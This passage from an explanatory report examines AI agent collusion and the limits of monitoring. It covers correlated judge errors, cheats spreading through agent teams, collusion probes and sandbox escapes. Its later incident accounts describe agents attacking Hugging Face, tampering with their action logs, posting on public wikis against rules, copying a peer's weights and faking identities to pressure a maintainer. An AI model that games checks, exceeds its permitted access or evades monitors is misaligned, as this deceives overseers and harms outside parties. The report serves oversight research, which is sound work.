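fully independent ones. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five small open models, with a ρ of 0.21. It was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

The best models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated. A majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average judge.

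Leading models from different companies made errors about as similar as those of three Google models, which limits how much an overseer gains by choosing a monitor from another company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with the small open models (ρ = 0.07).

Using a different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of AI judge, even when they reasoned at length. It lists possible causes including shared training and a tendency to read instructions too literally, but also disagreement among the human raters who set the correct answers.

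That last cause matters for all these studies, because a wrong answer key looks the same as an error that every judge shares. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their labels and found little change in ρ. This rules out careless labelling as the main cause, but not labels that are consistently wrong. The studies also test knowledge and preferences, so they give only indirect evidence of how often two models would overlook the same misconduct.

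### Do judges favour their own work?

Many earlier experiments found that models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of this apparent self-preference is confusion. The questions a model gets wrong are usually ones it finds hard, so it also struggles to recognise the better answer.

To separate favouritism from uncertainty, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered badly and swapped its answer for an equally bad one from another model. If the judge chose the other model's bad answer just as often, it had shown no favouritism. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that reflected extra preference for its own work. A small Qwen model preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Across the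 researchers' reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

Some bias remains, and it may be strongest when a model reviews what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten leading models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated, and weak or absent for actions by other models or people. Standard tests that use someone else's actions would therefore miss much of this bias.

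For the billing team, this makes A the worst judge of its own latest change. A separate agent running on the same model should be less partial. But *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* (2025) found that agents that had submitted deliberately flawed code requested other saboteurs as reviewers more often than chance would predict.

### When other agents see what got through

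In a larger team, a verdict also shows the other agents what they can get away with. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which rarely cheated on the faulty test when working alone but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

Agents in some teams cheated without a bad example to follow. When the record of past work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, from which agents could learn that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents that read the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that did not read it. The sentence did not permit cheating, which was still against the rules, but it revealed what the system actually checked.

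In one experiment, rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated themselves. The reviewer and the agents ran on the same model, so the model could recognise cheats almost perfectly as a reviewer and still copy them as a worker. A shared inability to spot cheats was therefore not the problem in this case.

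Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. This explains why the same cheat spread much further with an "accepted" label than without one. A cheat also supplies working code for a test that no honest solution can pass, which explains why agents copied even rejected cheats. Both seem to contribute.

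Vaid then put a single unlabelled cheat into networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

Each network also contained 64 agents that Vaid had set to behave honestly. Their example alone did little to curb cheating. In a related experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0 to 14%, presumably because it showed that honest work would not pass. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

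A teammate's warning worked much better if it came before the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. After reading a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had succeeded, while 82% cheated if the record already showed it as accepted. The warning also had to be where agents would notice it. A message in the team chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note in the record of submissions made almost no difference.

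Claude Opus 5.5's clean record in these experiments may not carry over to other tasks or models. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that small open models could pass cheating on to stronger ones, and that cheating could skew the assignment of work towards agents that cheated.

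### A hundred mathematicians and a faulty grader

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but in a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, the agents found a cheat themselves. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems with instructions not to cheat. They had a message board, private messages and a shared library to which the system added every accepted proof.

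The agents solved 37 problems honestly in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let the agent pass off trivial statements as proofs of hard ones. The system put these false proofs in the library, where other agents studied them and learned the method. Within about half an hour, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Of the 100 agents, 9 cheated readily, 5 cheated after first refusing, 24 refused and raised the alarm in some way, and 62 never noticed the flaw. The headline figure in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* is the share of all 100 agents that cheated, but among the 38 that knew about the flaw, the share was 37%. The researchers saw the same behaviour in other runs.

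The agents that gave in had seen that nobody enforced the rules. One concluded that the threat of losing all credit "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof, so every false proof left fewer problems for the honest agents. Like Vaid's agents, the ones that gave in treated whatever the grader accepted as allowed.

The agents that objected did so in different ways, according to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026). One discovered the false proofs after losing a difficult problem, warned others privately, filed formal reports and stopped working until someone restored fair conditions. Another confirmed the flaw without using it for credit and posted a public warning. Others wanted the cheats to lose their credit and the problems to be reopened. Several proposed a sound repair, checking that each proof established the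 intended statement.

### Why some agents reported

All 100 agents ran on the same model under the same rule, so neither the model nor the rule can explain why only some of them objected. The agents had different assigned personas and different experiences during the run. Losing a problem to a false proof gave an agent a reason to look closely at the library, but other agents that lost problems the same way joined in the cheating. Competition may better explain which agents noticed the cheating than how they responded to it.

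Clark notes that some of the agents that gave in and cheated also sent the organisers technical reports on the flaw. An overseer who receives such a report shouldn't assume that the sender's own work is honest.

Gemini 3.1 Pro informed on its peers in the mathematics study but protected a peer in the follow-up to the peer-preservation experiments. Kahn reports that in the follow-up, the model frequently copied a peer's weights to save it, even when running in Google's ordinary software for agents. In the mathematics study, the cheats took credit that honest agents could have earned, and they would have lost that credit if a complaint had succeeded. In the peer-preservation experiments, the model had nothing to gain from an honest report, and the peer would have been deleted.

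If those differences matter, rivals should report each other more readily than partners, and small penalties should lead to more reports than drastic ones. A and B are partners who depend on each other's approval, so they have less reason than the mathematicians to speak up. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and prompts differed in many other ways.

What an agent has to report also matters. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test, but doing so didn't require it to accuse a teammate, so the result doesn't show that it would report a colleague whose work had failed.

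Some agents may have behaved well because they suspected a test. One of the mathematicians guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat. Zhang found that when a Gemini model learned that another agent had broken a rule without punishment, it often treated this information as a trap in its reasoning. Agents that expect to be watched may report more often in experiments than they would at work.

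In the mathematics study, reporting had little effect because the agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat. They could send complaints through a feedback channel, which they assumed went directly to the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run. The researchers read the complaints afterwards.

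## Tests of whether observers can tell collusion from cooperation

In the mathematics study, the organisers could have learned about the false proofs by reading the complaints. When no agent reports anything, an overseer has to look for other evidence of collusion. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can come from what agents do, what they write, or what happens inside the models while they work.

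### What collusion costs the team

*Colosseum* measures how much agents' actions hurt the team. Its tasks, such as transferring hospital patients or assigning software jobs, have a score for every possible combination of choices. The measure, called regret, is the gap between the best possible score and the score the agents achieved.

Suppose A, B and a third agent, C, divide three jobs among themselves, one each. The team's score is the sum of the credits they earn.

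| Agent | Credit for the easy fix | Credit for the test suite | Credit for the old bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The best division gives A the old bug, B the test suite and C the easy fix, for a total of 17. But suppose A and B care only about their combined credit, and agree that A will claim the easy fix and B the test suite, leaving the old bug to C. Their combined credit rises from 11 to 12, while C's falls from 6 to 1. The team's total drops from 17 to 13, a regret of 4. The worst possible division scores 9, so the team has lost half of the 8 points at stake, which is a regret of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

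Regret alone doesn't prove collusion. Three other divisions also score 13, and the agents could reach any of them by honest mistake. But in those three, A and B together earn only 7 or 9, less than in the best division.

*Colosseum* therefore also compares the suspected group with the rest of the team. For each agent, it calculates how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The group's "coalition advantage" is the other agents' average missed gain minus the group's average missed gain.

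This second measure matters when a group benefits without harming the team's total. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to do this. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed about as low as in honest teams.

### When agents collude only on paper

*Colosseum* also had an AI judge read the agents' messages and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers gave two agents on each team a private channel and compared the results with those from teams that had only a public channel.

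| Result of adding a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to maximise the pair's combined credit |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

With ordinary instructions, an overseer who read only the messages would have seen little wrong. The rises in 11 models are weak evidence of collusion, because even a tiny rise counted and about half the models would show one by chance if the channel had no effect. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them even if it had not been private. In one message, an agent claims a job and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work, which an honest colleague could also have written.

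Even among pairs instructed to favour themselves, the judge's ratings predicted results poorly. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the rating and the pair's advantage was slightly negative.

*Colosseum* uses "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't carry it out. They may coordinate badly, have no useful move available or run into a safeguard. In some tests, colluders chose the same attractive job and interfered with each other. An overseer would miss these attempts by looking only at results, and would overestimate the harm by reading only the messages.

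The method assumes the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding, and it has mostly been tested on teams of identical models. Regret is also a poor measure for the billing agents, because customers lose nothing when B approves correct code without running the tests. Regret stays at zero until a fault such as the one on 29 February gets through. To catch the problem earlier, the engineer would have to count each skipped test as a loss in itself.

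### How much visible reasoning reveals

Monitors typically read a model's written planning as well as its actions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This works best if the model has to write out its thoughts to solve hard problems, and if what it writes reflects what it does. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

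凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that in an earlier study led by OpenAI, 13 models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning in only 0.1 to 15.4% of cases. Both studies gave models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models alter their reasoning in these ways unprompted.

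Monitors that saw only actions also missed some escape attempts. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the researchers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor still caught almost every attempt that required the most complex actions.

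A model can also leave wrongdoing out of its reasoning without trying to hide it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which all five models cheated. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked, they acknowledged it less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they meant to deceive anyone.

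The tests above all involved single agents. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* looked for signs of collusion in agents' reasoning during pricing experiments. It measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a full monopoly. Adjusting the internal activity of a small DeepSeek model moved pairs of its copies from 0.01 to 0.78 on this scale. An AI judge that read the agents' reasoning rated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven judges didn't detect the change either. Because the researchers created this mismatch between profits and reasoning artificially, the result shows that reasoning can fail to reveal collusion, but not how often that happens.

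### Looking for collusion inside the models

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) put a probe on every agent in a group and combined the probes' scores.

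An overseer could combine the agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or checking whether some agents' scores differ from the rest. The best choice probably depends on how many agents are colluding and how strong the signal is, and an overseer usually knows neither. In a team of ten agents, there are 1,013 possible colluding groups of two or more.

The Oxford-led team trained its probes on committee discussions built from 50 scenarios in 17 fields. It then tested the probes on unfamiliar tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and a blackjack game in which one player secretly helped another decide how much to bet. The agents ran on four open models from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

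The team reported results as AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the blackjack game, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00.

AI judges that read the players' conversation did much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Even after seeing examples from the committee task, a Claude Sonnet judge caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

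The near-perfect scores are for the best method on each model, and no method was best everywhere, so an overseer who had to choose one in advance might do worse. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had told the colluding agents to collude. The probes worked only partly when Rose and colleagues tried them on collusion that had developed without such an instruction. Reading the agents' messages would not always have helped either, since in one of these settings the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding runs.

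### Do the probes detect a decision or an instruction?

In the original tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They made these agents refuse by adding a note saying that the agent had decided not to go along. Most of the experiments used the Oxford committee scenarios and a mid-sized Qwen model.

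| How the researchers trained the probe | AUROC, colluders against refusers | AUROC with the instruction removed | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford method: colluders against honest agents | 0.46 | Not reported | 6% |
| Refusers and other lookalikes added as honest examples | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Agents free to join or refuse | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19 to 45%, depending on the honest examples |

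The Oxford method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Adding refusers to the training examples seemed to solve the problem, but most of the difference disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages, leaving the probe only the agents' own replies in an ordinary context. The drop was smaller with two other models and in a code-review task, where the scores fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

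Removing the instruction also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. Comparing only runs in which colluders received the instruction avoids this problem. The probe flagged 90% of the runs in which colluders acted on the instruction, and 59% of those in which they made no private deal and didn't vote for the option they were supposed to push.

Mohsin and Rahman also found that the timing of a test can inflate its results. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option scores 0.99 after the committee has voted but detects nothing before the vote. The main Oxford committee test also scored runs after the vote. To prevent a bad decision, an overseer needs a detector that works before the vote.

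The agents' decisions did leave some trace, which Mohsin and Rahman found by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose whether to join. The probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 without the instruction, but it was a weak detector. Its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly in private, so it may have learned to recognise private agreement more than bad intent.

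The probes don't respond only to written instructions, however. When the researchers trained a collusive goal into a model so that no instruction was needed, the probe in the second row separated the resulting agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995. Mohsin and Rahman think probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused. Detecting such a goal would still be useful if an outsider had given an agent an instruction the overseer couldn't see. But at the alarm threshold chosen on the earlier task, the second-row probe also flagged 21 to 28% of honest runs.

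The most relevant result for an overseer of A and B comes from runs of Alice and Bob's game in which nobody told the agents to collude. The probe did no better than chance, while a program that only counted the words in the agents' messages scored 0.89. The agents had openly discussed what they were doing. Access to a model's activations may therefore add little when agents have no reason to hide anything.

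### Telling agents that someone is watching

The pricing study's warnings about monitoring reduced collusion only modestly, and part of that reduction may be due to chance. On the study's profit scale, pairs of agents told simply to maximise profit averaged 0.44. The average was 0.28 when agents were warned about monitoring of their behaviour, 0.44 when warned about monitoring of their thoughts, and 0.28 when warned about both. Each condition had only 20 runs, and the margins of error overlap.

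When the agents were explicitly asked to avoid collusion, their score fell to 0.19, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. Their erratic pricing reduced their profits and made customers pay more. An investigator who looked only at profits would have thought the request had worked. GPT-5.4 responded better to such requests, so the small model may have been confused.

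A warning can also change the evidence that a monitor relies on. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state, one detector caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. False alarms almost disappeared too, because the warning lowered the scores of both colluding and honest agents. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the lost detection. An overseer who plans to announce monitoring should therefore set the threshold using agents that have been told about it.

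### Why most flagged pairs may be honest

Even a detector that does well in tests can be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose a company runs 10,000 pairs of agents, 1% of the pairs collude, and its detector catches 90% of colluding pairs but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The detector flags 90 of the 100 colluding pairs, but also 495 of the 9,900 honest pairs. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pairs, about 15%, are colluding.

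In general, if b is the share of pairs that collude, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged pairs that are colluding is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

When collusion is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate usually helps more than catching a few more colluders. The best version of the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 24% at a rate of 0.1%. If those rates held for the company's 10,000 pairs, 31% of flagged pairs would be colluding at the 1% setting and 71% at the 0.1% setting. But the stricter setting would miss 76 of the 100 colluding pairs.

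The 1% collusion rate is only an assumption. If half of all pairs colluded, 95% of the pairs flagged by the original detector would be colluding. Approving work without the required evidence was common in Alice and Bob's game, but the experiment was designed to produce that behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how common it is at work.

A second test of the flagged pairs can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would flag 81 of the 90 colluding pairs and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 77% of the pairs flagged twice would be colluding. A second probe would help far less if both probes reacted to private agreement, because they would tend to flag the same honest pairs. Checking whether the agents ran the required tests would be a better second step.

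False alarms waste the company's time and can disrupt honest teams. If an engineer needs two hours to investigate each pair, the 495 honest pairs take 990 hours, more than five times as long as the 90 colluding ones. The company might save that time by splitting up every flagged pair or wiping its memory. But the agents in an honest pair would then lose what they had learned about each other's reliability and have to start checking everything again.

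A detector may also flag the teams that cooperate best more often than its average false-alarm rate suggests, because honest agents that talk privately and reach agreement look most like colluders. If a flag lowers an agent's reward in training, agents may learn to share less with one another. Sharing less would have made it harder to find the right answer in Anthropic's group decisions, where each agent held facts that the others lacked.

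## Coordination observed outside the laboratory

Three cases of coordination between agents came to light in the summer of 2026. Nobody had told the agents to work together, and people had to reconstruct afterwards what they had done, whereas in the detection tests researchers knew in advance which agents were colluding. All three cases began in training or testing but reached real companies or websites.

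### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion, reaching some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

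OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a shared channel and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

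Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The timeline below combines their findings with OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
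| May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes in an internal software store. | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May. |
| 26 June to 6 July | Agents took control of the store, and their heavy use made it crash. | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym on 27 June but let the test continue. After the crash, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the notes. |
| 7 to 9 July | New test runs began. Within about a day, agents had set up a new message board. | OpenAI had approved the restart. |
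| 10 to 11 July | Agents found leaked Hugging Face login details, then a way into its systems. Hundreds joined in. | |
| 12 to 13 July | Many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. | Hugging Face locked out the rest. |
| 19 to 21 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face the next day. It told the public on 21 July. |

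OpenAI discovered its part in the attack seven days after the attack ended, through an alert about something else. Some staff had seen the message board weeks earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize its significance. Erasing the notes had little lasting effect, because the agents still had the same kind of task and a shared place to write.

The test was meant to measure the models' full capabilities, so OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and without a second model to check risky actions before they happened. In later tests, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the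 dangerous actions in each recorded run it examined. These results are preliminary, and the agents in the recorded runs had no chance to adapt to a reviewer.

### Why the agents joined

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%). OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

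Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool one.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

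| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the software they were attacking reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

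The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely. The list also has no category for imitation, which clearly played some part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then justified continuing by citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it".

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so this figure may overstate peer influence. The other agents may have given them a justification for something they were inclined to do anyway. Participation also jumped once an agent had confirmed that the way in worked, much as Vaid's agents copied a cheat after seeing it succeed.

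None of this requires trust built on a record of good work. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar problems, and they had known of each other for at most three days. They often tested each other's discoveries before using them, which is the opposite of trust as defined here.

Some agents formed working relationships. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information.

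These sacrifices are hard to explain with the theory of repeated games, since an agent about to finish has no later rounds in which others could return the favor. But many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. One tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it seems to have decided to go ahead, citing fairness among its reasons.

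The group also had to repair trust after an agent admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which set off an action. Agents then began signing important messages so that others could verify who had sent them, and at least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures made it easier to tell who had given an order, but not whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

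### How far the agents worked against oversight

The agents were trying to pass their tests, and they worked against oversight where they judged it to be an obstacle. Among the agents whose transcripts the investigators had, at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Agents developed ways to make false entries, which appear in about 7% of the transcripts. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and they found no agent that had managed to erase past actions from its record.

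The agents' reasoning about tampering was about the automatic scorer. They often reasoned about avoiding automatic security checks at both companies, but rarely and weakly about hiding from people. However, some described malicious changes to Hugging Face's files in harmless-sounding terms, which could have misled a human reader.

This was collusion even though the agents had no evident wish to escape human control. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and a successful fake would have misled it. Incident investigators also depend on the records the agents were learning to alter. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. These statements may refer to different attempts or different logs.

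Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen login details but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data. An agent with the same name as the one that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the third agent obeyed. Agents could restrain each other, but mostly did so over details of an attack they were continuing.

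No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered raising the alarm. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. In the mathematics study, where agents had a channel for complaints, many raised the alarm, but the models and tasks were also different, so the channel may not explain the difference.

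### Answers on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to Willison's account of the discovery, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), agents working on a web-research test had spent weeks exchanging messages on public wikis. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages on a German site from agents using 3,700 names they had given themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, since an agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

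The messages date from 11 May to 22 June, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. During the same weeks, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes in the company's software store. The overlap suggests a common origin, but the dates alone can't show that the same model was responsible.

The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Von Arx's team, quoted by Clark, believes the agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write on it. They used the wiki mainly to ask for and share answers. Nobody had asked them to coordinate. noze describes what brought them together as a focal point, the game theory term for a choice so obvious that separate parties settle on it without an agreement.

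Shared circumstances could therefore explain the meeting place. Trust would have mattered when an agent decided whether to use a stranger's answer. We can't tell from a posted answer whether the agents that read it checked it before using it.

Most of the activity served the task, but any post broke the rule against writing. Some messages went further and discussed how to get around the agents' restrictions or pose as the site's moderators. The posts are poor evidence of how many agents dissented, because an agent that found the wiki and left without writing would not appear in them.

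People outside OpenAI discovered the exchange more than ten weeks after the last of these messages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that others were finding more sites within hours of the discovery, and a news story carried by Euronext put the number at 10 or more. Fortune (2026) reports that the discovery renewed questions about how openly AI companies disclose their models' failures.

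### Accounts left for later agents

The third case comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, which covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. The later agents had the same goal as the first but no history with it, so relying on its work was closer to using a tool than to trusting a partner.

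The agents coordinated to solve the exercise, but the most serious deception in the incident targeted a person. An agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI credits human caution and good security practice with limiting the damage, and doesn't mention a warning from any agent.

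AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, but its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

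### What the cases cannot show

Unauthorised actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs, and if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often agents act this way in general. Some of AISI's later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials. Many of OpenAI's agents had solvable tasks and little reason to look for help. Both tests also ran with safeguards off, so neither figure applies to agents in ordinary use.

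The cases that people happened to find also don't show how many they missed. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert about its own systems and AISI's with an unusual data transfer, while the wiki messages were publicly visible for weeks. Agents that coordinate without setting off an alarm would be less likely to appear in any report. The billing agents would probably never appear in one, since they only approved each other's work.

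The causes are just as hard to separate. OpenAI points to impossible tasks, a model trained to be highly persistent, and messages from other agents. It also thinks that training models to collaborate through an official tool taught them to improvise their own channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. That increase gives some support to Anderson's concern that cooperative training can encourage collusion, but the same training rewarded persistence and some forms of cheating.

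AISI found that a faulty prompt had made some of its tasks look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they could have solved the task as intended. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agents understood that their actions affected real people.

An experiment could vary these factors one at a time, but investigators could not run one on OpenAI's research model. Wijk and colleagues had no access to it, and OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

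OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could examine, excluding the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the origin of the behaviour in training. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to work at Anthropic, criticises this narrow scope in Santos Paulo (2026), *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*. He also says that OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in incidents that OpenAI never disclosed. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and say that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

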